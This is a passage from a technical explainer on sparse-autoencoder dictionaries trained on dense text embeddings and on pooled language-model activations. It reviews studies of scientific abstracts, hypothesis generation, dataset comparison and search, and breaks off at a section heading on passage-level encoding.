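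Pooling several layers separately doesn't restore the links between latents. A latent in an early layer may appear in the same documents as one in a later layer, but testing whether the first causes the second requires changing the first at a particular token and running the model on from there. Adding the latent's direction to every token at once might well change the output, but that would only show that the direction can influence the model, not which token carried the information in the original run.

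Pooling token codes can also hide what the dictionary left out. Because the decoder only adds weighted directions and a constant, the mean of the token codes decodes to the mean of the token reconstructions. The distance between that mean and the mean activation reflects only the average of the token errors, in which errors in opposite directions cancel. If one token has an error of (2, 0) and another has (−2, 0), the average error is zero, although each token has a squared error of 4. A maximum-pooled code has no error term because it corresponds to no activation in the model.

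## Dictionaries trained on finished text embeddings

Researchers can avoid pooling token codes by training a dictionary on dense embeddings, each of which already represents a whole text. Each text then needs only one short code, but researchers can no longer examine individual tokens or layers.

### Scientific abstracts

In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) embedded about 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 machine-learning abstracts with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which produces a 1,536-entry vector for each abstract. They trained separate TopK dictionaries for the two fields and focused on three sizes: 16 active latents out of 3,072, 32 out of 6,144, and 64 out of 9,216. These explained 77%, 84% and 88% of the variance in the astrophysics embeddings, and the machine-learning figures were within a percentage point of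 those.

With the number of active latents held fixed, the unexplained share fell as a power of the dictionary size $n$. For astrophysics with 64 active latents, the fit was

$$L(n) = 0.46\,n^{-0.15}$$

Doubling the dictionary size therefore cuts the error by about 10%. Doubling the number of active latents cut it by 20% to 22% in the smallest astrophysics dictionaries. This formula has no minimum error, unlike the one for Gemma 2 9B, but the dictionary sizes only ranged from 3,072 to 12,288, so the fit can't show whether the error would eventually level off. The explained variance also doesn't show whether a search engine would return the same papers from the reconstructed vectors. O'Neill and colleagues left that test to future work.

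GPT-4o labeled each latent after seeing the five abstracts that activated it most strongly, along with random abstracts that didn't activate it. GPT-4o-mini then used the label to predict which of six abstracts activated the latent, giving each a confidence between −1 and 1. Three of the six did. The score is the correlation between these confidences and whether each abstract activated the latent. Median scores for the three dictionaries ranged from 0.85 to 0.98 in astrophysics and from 0.65 to 0.71 in machine learning. Smaller dictionaries with fewer active latents scored higher, probably because they learn broader topics that are easier to name.

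A score based on six abstracts is coarse. If the judge is equally confident about every abstract, one mistake lowers the score from 1 to 0.71, which is about what the typical machine-learning latent scored.

### Do document latents score higher?

*Sparse Autoencoders for Dense Text Embeddings Reveal Hierarchical Feature Sub-Structure* (Ye, O'Neill and colleagues, 2024) claims higher interpretability scores for these dictionaries than for ones trained on language-model activations. The abstract doesn't name the language-model dictionaries, texts or scoring method used, and the longer paper by O'Neill and colleagues doesn't include the comparison. The claim is hard to assess without those details, but the longer paper gives several reasons to doubt that a higher score would mean better latents.

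The choice of text alone can change the score a lot. The astrophysics and machine-learning dictionaries used the same embedding model, training method and judge, yet their median scores differed by at least 0.14 and in some cases by about 0.3. A gap of that size between embedding latents and language-model latents could be due entirely to differences in the texts.

The task is also easier for documents. The older protocol for token latents requires a model to predict how strongly a latent responds to each token. A judge of document latents only has to decide whether an abstract fits a label such as "Cosmic Microwave Background", and half of the abstracts it is shown do. As with the label "the word stop", random inactive examples make the task easier still because they seldom include the near misses that would show that a label is too broad.

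A narrow field makes the test harder, because every inactive example comes from the same field and a label like "astronomy" would fail. But it may also produce better latents. The forum post *domain specific saes* describes three ways of fitting a dictionary for Gemma 2B, a small Google model, to a narrow domain. Human raters in a blind test judged the latents from one of them to be of higher quality, so training on a narrow domain can improve language-model latents too. A fair comparison would train both kinds of dictionary on the same abstracts, pool the token codes to one per abstract, and use the same judge and inactive examples for both. Until someone reports that comparison, the claim is weak evidence that embeddings are easier to decompose.

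A high score also doesn't establish what a direction means outside the texts used for labelling. O'Neill and colleagues compared the dictionaries for the two fields and found ten pairs of highly interpretable latents whose directions were almost identical (cosine similarity above 0.95) but whose labels had little in common. One direction was labelled "Substructure in dark matter and galaxies" in astrophysics and "Subgraphs and their representations" in machine learning. Each label may be accurate in its own field, but the direction may represent something more general, perhaps parts of a larger structure.

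Most latents had no close match in the other field's dictionary, and the few that did were mainly on subjects where the fields overlap. For the eight astrophysics latents about machine learning, the nearest directions in the other dictionary had an average cosine similarity of only 0.59, but using those directions' labels instead lowered the score by only 0.07. This supports the workshop paper's claim that some features are shared across fields, though only for a small part of each dictionary.

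### Feature families

Those eight latents form what O'Neill and colleagues call a feature family, in which a broad "parent" latent is active alongside several narrower "children". A family exists within one dictionary, unlike feature splitting, which relates latents across dictionaries of different sizes.

To find families, O'Neill and colleagues took the latents with good labels and counted how many abstracts activated each pair. They divided this count by the number of abstracts that activated one of the two. If a broad latent is active on 1,000 abstracts, a narrow one on 100, and both on 80, the ratio is 0.08 relative to the broad latent and 0.8 relative to the narrow one. They discarded ratios below 0.1, kept the strongest links that connect the latents without forming loops, and pointed each link from the more common latent (the parent) to the rarer one. A family consists of a latent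 with no parent and all its descendants. They then removed the parents and searched again for smaller families.

The median family had between five and seven members, and 23% to 41% of latents belonged to a family with a reliable shared label. In a true hierarchy, children should appear with their parent much more often than with each other. They did so about 7 to 12 times as often in astrophysics, where the hierarchy is fairly clear, but only 1.2 to 3.5 times as often in machine learning, where it is weak. Some of the hierarchy comes from the method, which always makes the more common latent the parent.

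Latents can also have similar directions when their subjects are largely unrelated. In the largest astrophysics dictionary, the latents for Lyman Break Galaxies (LBG) and Lemaître-Tolman-Bondi (LTB) models both had "Luminous Blue Variables" (LBV) as their nearest match in a smaller dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues suspect that the similar spelling of the abbreviations affected the embeddings.

### Steering a search

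Raising a latent in a document code adds more of its direction to the decoded vector, as it does in a token code. If the text is a search query, the edit changes which papers are nearest to it. O'Neill and colleagues tested this on 50 queries per field. For each query, they set one active latent to zero and activated an inactive one. A language model compared the top ten papers before and after the edit, then chose from five options which feature had gone up or down. As a baseline, another language model reworded the query to achieve the same change.

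When the edited query had a cosine similarity of 0.75 to the original, the judge identified the latent edits about 20% more accurately than the rewrites. In *Steering semantic search with interpretable features from sparse autoencoders*, Ye, O'Neill and colleagues report a smaller advantage of about 10% at equal similarity. The test shows that the edits have recognisable effects, but it does not show that they help people find more useful papers. It also used only latents with label scores above 0.9, so a typical machine-learning latent would have been excluded.

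Stronger edits were less precise. The query quickly moved away from its original meaning once the change in a latent exceeded 0.1, and strong edits often also activated related latents. Editing whole families beat rewriting only when the aim was to reduce a topic, possibly because reducing a topic means lowering all its narrower latents, while adding one doesn't require raising them all.

### Generating hypotheses from labelled text

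*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of dictionary to look for features of a text that predict an outcome, such as whether readers click on a headline. Its method, HypotheSAEs, first trains a TopK dictionary of roughly a thousand latents on text-embedding-3-small vectors from the dataset. It then fits a regression that predicts the outcome from the latents, with a penalty on coefficient size that sets most coefficients to exactly zero. The method adjusts the penalty until the desired number of latents remains.

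GPT-4o then reads ten texts that activate a chosen latent strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and describes the difference. It does this three times, and GPT-4o-mini tests each description on 200 texts. The best description becomes a hypothesis, such as "asks a question directly to the reader". The weak examples also activate the latent, so a vague description of the general topic is less likely to pass than it would be if the strong examples were compared with random texts.

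A latent may predict the outcome while its description doesn't, so Movva and colleagues derived a limit on how much prediction the description can lose. Let $Z$ be 1 when the latent is active and 0 otherwise, let $\hat{Z}$ be 1 when the text fits the description, and let $Y$ be the outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. The separation score $S$ is the difference in average outcome between texts with and without the feature:

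$$S(\hat{Z}) = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \hat{Z}=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \hat{Z}=0]\,\big|$$

They proved that

$$|S(\hat{Z}) - S(Z)| \le \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision}, \text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\hat{Z}=0],\, \Pr[Z=0])}$$

Here, precision is the share of texts fitting the description that activate the latent, and recall is the share of texts activating the latent that fit the description. Suppose both are 0.85, and the latent and the description each apply to 10% of texts. The limit is then 0.15 / 0.9, or about 0.17. If the latent has a separation score of 0.30, the description must score at least 0.13, but if the latent scores 0.15, the formula does not guarantee that the description's score is positive. The significant hypotheses about headlines scored between 0.09 and 0.26, so the result is more useful for explaining why accurate descriptions matter than for guaranteeing that any particular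 hypothesis will hold.

The experiments compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods. BERTopic groups embeddings into topics. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and uses a language model to describe the network's units. HypoGeniC prompts a language model with labelled examples to generate hypotheses directly. In one test, the outcome was whether a Wikipedia article belonged to any of five topics, and the methods had to recover the topics. Three other tests used real outcomes, which were clicks on headlines, ratings in Yelp restaurant reviews, and the party of speakers in the US Congress. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per real dataset. GPT-4o-mini marked which held-out texts fitted each hypothesis, and a regression tested whether each hypothesis still predicted the outcome when the others were included.

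| Method | F1 on the five topics | Significant hypotheses, out of 60 | Time on the speeches | Cost on the speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 0.58 | 45 | 18 minutes | $1.29 |
| BERTopic | 0.48 | 23 | 3 minutes | $0.19 |
| NLParam | 0.15 | 24 | 905 minutes | $69.92 |
| HypoGeniC | 0.15 | 20 | 575 minutes | $11.02 |

NLParam and HypoGeniC cost more than HypotheSAEs because they run a language model on every training text, while HypotheSAEs uses one only for the latents it has selected. They cost more even though they used 20,000 speeches and HypotheSAEs used 114,000. Writing one description per latent without checking it cut the cost of HypotheSAEs to $0.15, and its results were still better than BERTopic's.

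Many of the significant effects are small, since even a weak effect can be significant with thousands of held-out examples. AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The individual headline hypotheses had AUCs of 0.51 to 0.58, and all 20 together reached 0.69. HypoGeniC predicted Yelp ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs, but partly with hypotheses that nearly restate the rating, such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience". Hypotheses from HypotheSAEs, such as mentions of food poisoning, give a researcher more to investigate.

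Some of the hypotheses also add to earlier findings. A well-known list of phrases that distinguish Republican from Democratic speeches gave an AUC of 0.61. Adding 33 significant hypotheses from a larger run of HypotheSAEs raised it to 0.74, and 28 of them remained significant after accounting for the phrases. The hypotheses were also easier to interpret than the phrases. For example, the phrase "oil companies" is associated with Democrats, but the corresponding hypothesis specifies that the speaker criticises the companies.

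Later work changes how the latents are chosen. Suppose a style of argument is more common among Republicans in speeches on energy but among Democrats in speeches on health. The two effects could cancel across all speeches, and the regression would then drop the latent. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) lets researchers account for such groupings when selecting latents. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) instead takes its latents from a dictionary trained on an outside corpus, so the candidate features are fixed before anyone analyses the new data.

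Repeatability is also a problem. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that dictionaries trained on the same model and data learned substantially different features from different random starting points. If embedding dictionaries behave the same way, a second run of HypotheSAEs could propose different hypotheses. Testing on held-out texts guards against false hypotheses, but it can't reveal true ones that the dictionary missed. Researchers should therefore run the method several times before concluding that a feature doesn't matter.

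### What a finished embedding leaves out

A dictionary trained on finished embeddings describes only the embedding model's final output. The model has already combined the tokens into one vector, so the code doesn't show which words activated a latent or how the layers produced the vector. No layers follow the embedding, so a researcher can't trace a circuit as Marks and colleagues did. As with any reader model, the code also gives no information about the internals of the model that wrote the text.

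What happens after the embedding is much easier to explain. Search systems often compare a query $q$ with a document $d$ by multiplying their vectors entry by entry and adding the results. If the dictionary writes the query as a sum of directions $w_i$ with strengths $z_i$, plus a constant $b$ and an error $e$, the search score splits in the same way:

$$q \cdot d = \sum_i z_i\,(w_i \cdot d) + b \cdot d + e \cdot d$$

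Each term in the sum is one latent's exact contribution to the score, except the last, which is the contribution of everything the dictionary doesn't capture. A researcher who rescaled the embeddings before training, as O'Neill and colleagues did, has to undo the rescaling first. The dictionary can therefore help explain why two vectors match, but not why the embedding model produced them.

Training for similarity also affects which properties of a text the embedding retains. The sparse code can then lose distinctions that the embedding keeps, such as the one between "the trial succeeded" and "the trial did not succeed". If the two vectors differ only slightly, using a latent to represent the difference does little to reduce the reconstruction error that the dictionary is trained to minimise.

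Language-model activations may keep properties that embeddings give little weight to. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* reports that latents from Llama 3.3 70B can group texts differently than semantic embeddings do, for example by their approach to reasoning. Jiang and colleagues also criticise dense embeddings for giving researchers too little control over which property they compare.

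But embeddings encode more than topics. O'Neill and colleagues found latents for humorous writing and for critiques of scientific theories, and HypotheSAEs found one for questions addressed to the reader. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* reports latents for syntactic and pragmatic categories in sentence-embedding models such as E5. It is therefore worth using a classifier to check whether the dense vectors keep the property a researcher needs before training a dictionary on them.

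## Pooling a token-level dictionary into one vector per document

A dictionary for token activations can also produce one vector per document. The activations come from a model that wasn't trained for text similarity. Jiang and colleagues tested such vectors on four kinds of text analysis, using Llama 3.3 70B as the reader model.

### Labels, counts and filters

Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained the dictionary on activations from layer 50 of Llama, using LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chatbot conversations. In an earlier forum post on the project, Nick, Lily and colleagues explain that they pool by maximum to capture a property's strongest presence anywhere in the text rather than its average. They didn't investigate other pooling rules thoroughly.

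A language model labels each latent from ten phrases that activate it and ten that don't. Labels already existed for 61,521 of the 65,536 latents. The rest may be missing because Goodfire removed many harmful features, which is a problem for anyone searching for harmful text. The existing labels also vary in quality. As many as 537 latents share the label "Offensive request from the user", and a latent labelled "black holes" is active only on the token "black". For some analyses, Jiang and colleagues therefore write new labels from texts in the dataset they are studying.

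To count how common a property is, they binarise the vector, setting an entry to 1 if its latent is active on at least one token and to 0 otherwise. The binary vector records which of more than 60,000 properties appear in a document, but not how strongly. To study one aspect of the texts, such as tone, they keep only the latents whose labels match it. This filtering doesn't work on a dense embedding, because its entries have no labels.

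### Differences between collections

If a latent is active in 300 of 1,000 answers from one model and 100 of 1,000 from another, its frequency difference is 20 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues rank the latents by this difference. When there are several other collections, they compare the target with the one where the latent is most frequent, so a top latent has to be more frequent in the target than in any of the others.

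The first tests used data with a known difference, namely film descriptions sorted by genre and chatbot responses written in different tones. GPT-5 scored how well the top five latents matched that difference, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one. The average was 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones. When GPT-5 instead read both collections and named the main difference itself, its answers scored 0.90 for genres and 0.78 for tones. The dictionary therefore has no clear advantage in accuracy when there is one obvious difference to find.

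To find unknown differences, a language model relabels the top 200 latents and condenses them into at most ten hypotheses. A judge model then checks every response for each hypothesised property. On 1,000 chat prompts, Grok-4 asked for more context or detail more often than nine other leading models, at a rate 45.6 points above that of GPT-5, which came second.

Jiang and colleagues compared the method with two baselines in which Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap Google model, reads the responses to each prompt side by side and lists the differences. One baseline then summarises the lists and the other clusters them. The clustering baseline found almost the same habit in Grok-4 of ending responses with an invitation to continue or clarify (a difference of 46.1 points). But neither baseline detected the garbled characters in responses from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, where the dictionary found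 a difference of 35.4 points.

The dictionary's hypotheses had larger confirmed differences, on average, than the baselines' hypotheses. When the comparison involved many models, more of the dictionary's hypotheses also passed the judge's check. When it involved only two sets of responses, the pass rates were similar. In that case, the dictionary's hypotheses together covered about as many of the target's distinctive responses as the baselines' did, or slightly fewer.

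The clearest gain was that generating the hypotheses took fewer tokens. One comparison below is between Vicuna-7B and LLaVA-Next, an image-and-text model whose language part comes from Vicuna.

| Comparison | Dictionary | Summarising baseline | Clustering baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three leading models, each against nine others | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
| LLaVA-Next against Vicuna-7B | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
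| Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without a system prompt | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

The dictionary used about 2 to 8 times fewer tokens than the baselines. The saving was largest when comparing many models, because Llama reads each response once and the researchers can reuse the vector in every comparison, while the baselines reprocess the responses each time. The ratio also depends on how efficient the baseline is. In the forum post, the language-model method used 3.3 million tokens on the LLaVA comparison, about twice as many as either baseline in the later paper. The saving in money or computing could be quite different, since these totals count a token read by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model the same as one processed by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

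### Planted correlations

The binarised vectors can also show which properties tend to occur in the same documents. Jiang and colleagues measure this with normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln \dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\ln p(i,j)}$$

$p(i)$ is the share of documents in which latent $i$ is active, and $p(i,j)$ is the share in which latents $i$ and $j$ are both active. The score is 0 if the latents are independent and 1 if they only appear together. If two latents are each active in 1% of documents and both active in 0.8%, their score is 0.91.

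A dictionary of this size has about two billion pairs of latents, and many strong correlations are obvious, such as "dog" with "pet". The method therefore keeps pairs with a high NPMI whose labels have dissimilar dense embeddings.

To test the method, Jiang and colleagues added generated texts to a corpus of 10,000 documents. Some were in Croatian and full of emojis, some discussed baseball rules in slang, and some gave conservative economic opinions in an academic style. Relevant pairs appeared among the candidates even when these texts made up only 0.1% of the corpus.

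As a baseline, a language model read the corpus in ten batches and named up to ten correlations in each. The researchers looked for four correlations, two of them from the economic texts, which linked economics to conservatism and to an academic tone. When planted texts made up 0.2% of the corpus, the model found one of the four in one batch and none in the other nine. At 1%, it found the baseball slang in all ten batches but the Croatian emojis in only one.

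The dictionary was more sensitive than the language model, but it left more of the work to a person, so this comparison favours it somewhat. Jiang and colleagues already knew what to look for, and counted a pair as relevant if its labels contained certain keywords, such as "Slavic" and "emoji". A researcher without that knowledge would have to notice the pair in a list of candidates, while the language model had to include the correlation among its ten answers.

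Pooling adds to that work. Some pairs of latents correlate only because the same token activates both, and the researchers had to go back to the token codes to remove those pairs.

### Grouping and searching by a chosen property

Filtering the vector changes which texts count as similar. Jiang and colleagues took 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and kept the 500 latents whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning". The solutions fell into three groups by style. One used words like "first" and "then", another used connectives such as "so" and "since", and the third stated its steps directly. Dense embeddings grouped the same solutions by content, such as money or time, and so did an embedding model that takes written instructions, even when told to group by reasoning style.

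A judge model given only descriptions of the groups assigned 55% to 75% of the solutions to the correct group, compared with about 33% by chance. For the dense embedding's groups, the range was 42% to 98%. The style groups are real, but their boundaries are less clear.

The same approach failed on tweets labelled by sentiment or emotion, where neither the filtered latents nor the dense embeddings matched the human labels. The forum post suggests this is because every latent counts equally when the method compares texts. If a dictionary has many latents for kinds of sadness and few for surprise, two sad tweets can look further apart than a sad tweet and a surprised one. Nothing in the training of Llama or the dictionary makes distance between codes match similarity in meaning.

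For search, Jiang and colleagues wrote 30 to 50 queries for each of six collections of 10,000 texts. The queries describe properties that a text may have but never mention, such as showing a model stuck in a loop. The method finds latents with labels close to the query, has a language model pick and rank the relevant ones, and scores each document by a weighted sum of their strengths.

The measure is mean average precision. At each relevant document, it takes the share of documents up to that rank that are relevant, then averages these shares. If the only two relevant documents are at ranks 1 and 4, the shares are 1 and 0.5, so the average precision is 0.75. The strongest baseline has a language model write example phrases for the query, then searches for texts whose OpenAI embeddings are close to those of the phrases.

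| Collection | Dense embedding with example phrases | Dictionary | Both rankings combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat prompts | 0.412 | 0.361 | 0.470 |
| Chat responses | 0.373 | 0.418 | 0.476 |
| Reasoning traces | 0.333 | 0.409 | 0.396 |
| The Pile (mixed web and other text) | 0.446 | 0.443 | 0.530 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.524 | 0.529 | 0.585 |
| Short stories | 0.406 | 0.468 | 0.496 |

The dictionary scores clearly higher on three collections, about the same on two and lower on chat prompts. Combining the two methods' rankings gives the best score on every collection except the reasoning traces, which suggests that the methods find different documents. Jiang and colleagues chose the settings for both methods on these same collections, so all the scores may be slightly too high.

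Scores on individual queries vary much more than the averages. For responses stuck in a loop, the dictionary scored 0.532 and the baseline 0.129. The plain dense embedding tended to return texts about repetition, while the dictionary returned texts that repeated themselves. For prompts asking for a fictional story, however, the dictionary scored only 0.110 and the baseline 0.719. The top latent's label, a request for creative writing, seems to fit that query, but a good label doesn't guarantee that the latent is active on all the texts it should detect. Jiang and colleagues name feature absorption as one of the method's weaknesses.

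### Does the reader need to be large?

Running every document through a 70-billion-parameter model takes a lot of compute, so Jiang and colleagues compared its latents with those of Llama 3.1 8B. As far as they know, the two models' dictionaries had the same design, size and kind of training data. They sampled 100 latents that were each active in more than 10% of the documents, relabelled them, and had a judge decide which documents fitted each label. They then used the F1 score to measure how well each latent's activity agreed with the judge's decisions.

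The larger reader had a clearly higher median F1 on GPT-5 responses, which are similar to the chat data used to train the dictionaries, but not on biology abstracts or the Pile. With the original labels instead of new ones, the larger reader scored about equally well on all three collections, while the smaller reader's scores varied more. These results cover only common latents, and rare ones often matter more in a search for unusual behaviour.

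The size of the dictionary may matter more than the size of the model that reads the text. With Google's smaller Gemma 2 models, dictionaries of 16,000 latents gave similar search results for the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter models, and wider dictionaries did better. The 16,000-latent dictionary for the 2-billion-parameter model found none of the planted correlations. It had no latent with "Croatian" or "Slavic" in its label, so it couldn't have found the correlation between Croatian texts and emojis. The training data also limits what a dictionary can find. On the Pile, the top latent for questions about programming had a label about a user asking for explanations, and the dictionary scored 0.197 on that query, against 0.759 for the baseline.

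A smaller reader would reduce the cost, but Jiang and colleagues still list higher computing cost than dense embeddings among the method's limits.

### From a phrase in the training data to a habit in Tulu-3

Tulu-3 is an open model that the Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B, partly on a public collection of example prompts and responses. Jiang and colleagues separately embedded the prompts and responses from 10,000 of these examples and looked for correlations between their latents. Latents for mathematics, lists and LaTeX (a notation for formulas) in the prompts correlated with latents for "hope" in the responses.

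This correlation comes from the sentence "I hope it is correct", which appears in many responses to maths prompts. The sentence came from a formatting instruction given to the model that generated the data, and it's unclear whether anyone meant Tulu-3 to learn it. The language-model baseline, which read the same examples in batches of 1,000, didn't find the correlation.

At this point the finding was only about the training data. A model can see a phrase many times in training without repeating it, or repeat it only in certain contexts. Jiang and colleagues used further correlations and differences between parts of the dataset to list five features of a prompt that might trigger the phrase. They checked that maths prompts whose responses contained the phrase had these features, then generated new problems that varied the features separately. For example, a problem could have one part or several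 numbered parts, and could involve a character in a scenario or no character.

Tulu-3 had learned the phrase and used it most on problems with several parts and a character. It also used the phrase on some coding problems with both features, although the correlation had come from maths examples. It used the phrase less often on coding problems with one part and no character. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's fine-tuned version of the same base model, never used the phrase on these problems.

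The comparison with Meta's version makes it very likely that Tulu-3 learned the habit from its fine-tuning data. Retraining Tulu-3 without the phrase would test this more directly. It would also show whether the model learned the link with characters and lists from these examples or from elsewhere in the training mixture.

### Reading a text is not reading its author

In this case, Llama's latents for the training examples suggested a hypothesis about Tulu-3 without anyone examining Tulu-3's activations. The evidence for the hypothesis came from Tulu-3's answers to new prompts, which could be checked for the phrase without a dictionary. Findings from a reader model's latents are about the text, so a claim about the model that wrote the text, or trained on it, needs a separate test of that model's behaviour.

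A difference between two sets of responses might not come from the models. GPT-OSS-120B may tend to generate the garbled characters found in its responses, or they may have appeared when someone saved or converted the text. Llama would represent the characters the same way in either case. Generating the responses again with different software would be a simple way to find out.

Jiang and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.5 Flash coding problems after telling it in a system prompt that it was being evaluated. Its responses contained a structured, step-by-step analysis 22.3 points more often than with no system prompt. Having any system prompt may explain much of this effect, because telling Gemini that it was deployed in production raised a similar property by 18.2 points. Even a large difference between the two prompts would show only that the wording changes the responses, not that Gemini recognises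 a test and tries harder.

In a study of OpenAI models, Jiang and colleagues ran a behavioural test like the one on Tulu-3. From GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, a latent for role-play in prompts correlated increasingly strongly with a latent for poetic descriptions of nature in responses. After relabelling the second latent, they hypothesised that newer models more often personify objects during role-play. They then wrote 185 new role-play prompts with GPT-4o and had a judge assess the responses. Personification increased with each generation, and GPT-5 personified objects in almost every response. The researchers had picked this pair of latents from about 70 pairs largely because it looked interesting, so the test supports this trend but doesn't show how many of the others would hold.

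The same kind of vector does describe a model's internal state when the reader and the target are the same model. A language model computes each token's activation from that token and the ones before it, so if it rereads its own answer after exactly the same prompt, it reproduces the activations it had while writing, apart from rounding. Leaving out the system prompt or any hidden reasoning would change the activations, even though the answer is the same. In Jiang and colleagues' setup, only text written by Llama 3.3 70B could meet these conditions.

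Pooled latents describe the model they came from, which is easy to lose track of when a different model is being trained. In *Teach the Way It Thinks*, Jing, Dai and colleagues (2026) used pooled latents to arrange maths problems for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for correct answers. They took the mean and maximum of latents over each problem and its solution, added simple measures such as length, and sorted the problems into ten clusters, treating each as a "functional region" of the model. But the latents came from Qwen3-1.7B, while the models in training were Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and its 7B version, so the clusters describe how Qwen3-1.7B represents the problems.

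A separate step, which chose the problems to keep, did use the 1.5B model's own dictionary. It projected the model's gradients, which show how training on a problem would change the model, onto the dictionary's directions. For the 1.5B model, the reader and the target are therefore the same in this step.

With both steps, average accuracy rose from 49.5% to 52.6% for the 1.5B model and from 60.0% to 61.9% for the 7B model. These gains are good evidence that the arrangement helps training, but much weaker evidence for functional regions inside the trained models, because the clusters could help simply by grouping similar problems.

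### How sparse is the pooled vector?

In the Llama dictionary, an average of about 121 latents, or 0.18% of the total, are active on each token. Taking the maximum over a document gives a non-zero value for every latent that was active on any token, so the number of non-zero entries in the pooled vector never decreases as the text gets longer. It grows more slowly when the same latents recur across tokens.

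At one extreme, the same 121 latents are active on every token, and the document vector is as sparse as a token's code. At the other, every token activates a completely new set, and all 65,536 latents have been active after about 542 tokens. If every latent had the same independent chance of being active on each token, the expected share active somewhere in a document of $T$ tokens would be

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{121}{65{,}536}\right)^{T}$$

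This gives 17% for 100 tokens, 60% for 500 and 98% for 2,048, a length just above that of the longest texts Jiang and colleagues studied. Real documents should stay well below these figures, because they keep to a few topics and some latents are active far more often than others. But even if each token added only ten new latents on average, a text of 2,000 tokens would activate about 20,000, or 31% of the dictionary. That is many more non-zero entries than the 1,536 in the dense OpenAI embeddings O'Neill and colleagues used, and too many for anyone to read.

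Length can also distort comparisons between collections. A longer text gives every latent more chances to be active, although the forum post describes the pooled vector as independent of a text's length. A latent that is active on a random 0.1% of tokens will appear in about 18% of 200-token answers and 55% of 800-token answers, a difference of 37 points between two models that differ only in how much they write. The judge removes some of these false differences by checking for the property itself, but longer answers are also more likely to show most properties. Comparing answers of similar length would be a better safeguard.

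A vector with many active latents does little harm when the researcher already knows which property matters, because the irrelevant latents can be filtered out. The maths experiment kept 500 latents, and a search uses only those relevant to the query. The number of active latents is a bigger problem in open-ended exploration, where a person has to decide which of thousands are worth reading about. Ranking latents by how much more common they are in one collection than another helps, but this can't be done with a single document. Raising the activation threshold would also shorten the list, but could lose weak signals. Averaging the activations before encoding them with TopK avoids the build-up of active latents, because TopK then fixes their number for the whole passage.

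## Encoding passages instead of tokens

Averaging a passage's activations before encoding them can reveal a steady topic that latents for single words would otherwise obscure. In a September 2026 preprint, Wang and colleagues tested whether training on averages changes what the latents represent. They trained five kinds of dictionary on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open model from Alibaba. Each dictionary has 65,536 latents, with an average of 128 active per code, and was trained on the same billion tokens of the Pile.

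The training text consists of pairs of neighbouring chunks. Wang and colleagues ran each chunk through Qwen separately, so its activations contain no information from its neighbour. All five dictionaries were trained on the same text, but a billion tokens make only about five million chunks, so the token-level dictionaries were trained on roughly 200 times as many vectors.

### Five training objectives

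In the table, $h_t$ is a token activation, $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the average activations of two neighbouring chunks, and $\hat{y}(x)$ is the dictionary's decoded output for $x$. All five losses also include a small term that revives dead latents.

| Dictionary | Encodes | Main loss |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Each token | $\lVert \hat{y}(h_t) - h_t \rVert^2$ |
| Temporal | Each token | $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.8\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{high}}) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}}$ |
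| Mean-Chunk | Chunk average | $\lVert \hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_A \rVert^2$ |
| Cross-Chunk | Chunk average | $\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_B \rVert^2 + \lVert \hat{y}(\mu_B) - \mu_A \rVert^2\right)$ |
| Joint-Chunk | Chunk average | $0.8\,E_{\text{self}} + 0.2\,E_{\text{partner}}$ |

For Temporal, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}$ is the BatchTopK loss and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{high}}$ is the error using only the first fifth of the latents. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}}$ falls when adjacent tokens have similar codes in that fifth. For Joint-Chunk, $E_{\text{self}}$ and $E_{\text{partner}}$ are the errors on the chunk itself and on its neighbour, each divided by the error of always predicting the average. Joint-Chunk predicts the neighbour using only the first half of its latents.

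Mean-Chunk encodes passages, whereas BatchTopK encodes tokens. Cross-Chunk differs from Mean-Chunk only in that it predicts neighbouring passages. Comparing the three methods can therefore separate the effect of encoding passages from the effect of predicting neighbours.

Cross-Chunk can lower its loss by dropping detail. Suppose two neighbouring chunks have averages $\mu_A = s + d_A$ and $\mu_B = s + d_B$, where $s$ is a topic they share and $d_A$ and $d_B$ are unrelated details, each with an average of zero and an expected squared length of 1. If Mean-Chunk decodes only $s$, its error is 1, and adding the detail $d_A$ brings the error down to 0. If Cross-Chunk decodes only $s$, its error is also 1, but adding $d_A$ raises the expected error to

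$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert (s + d_A) - (s + d_B) \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert d_A \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert d_B \rVert^2 = 2$$

A latent for a detail that appears in only one chunk makes the prediction worse, so training favours latents for what the chunks share. This is often the topic, but it can also be the language, formatting or writing style.

### What 93.8% fidelity means here

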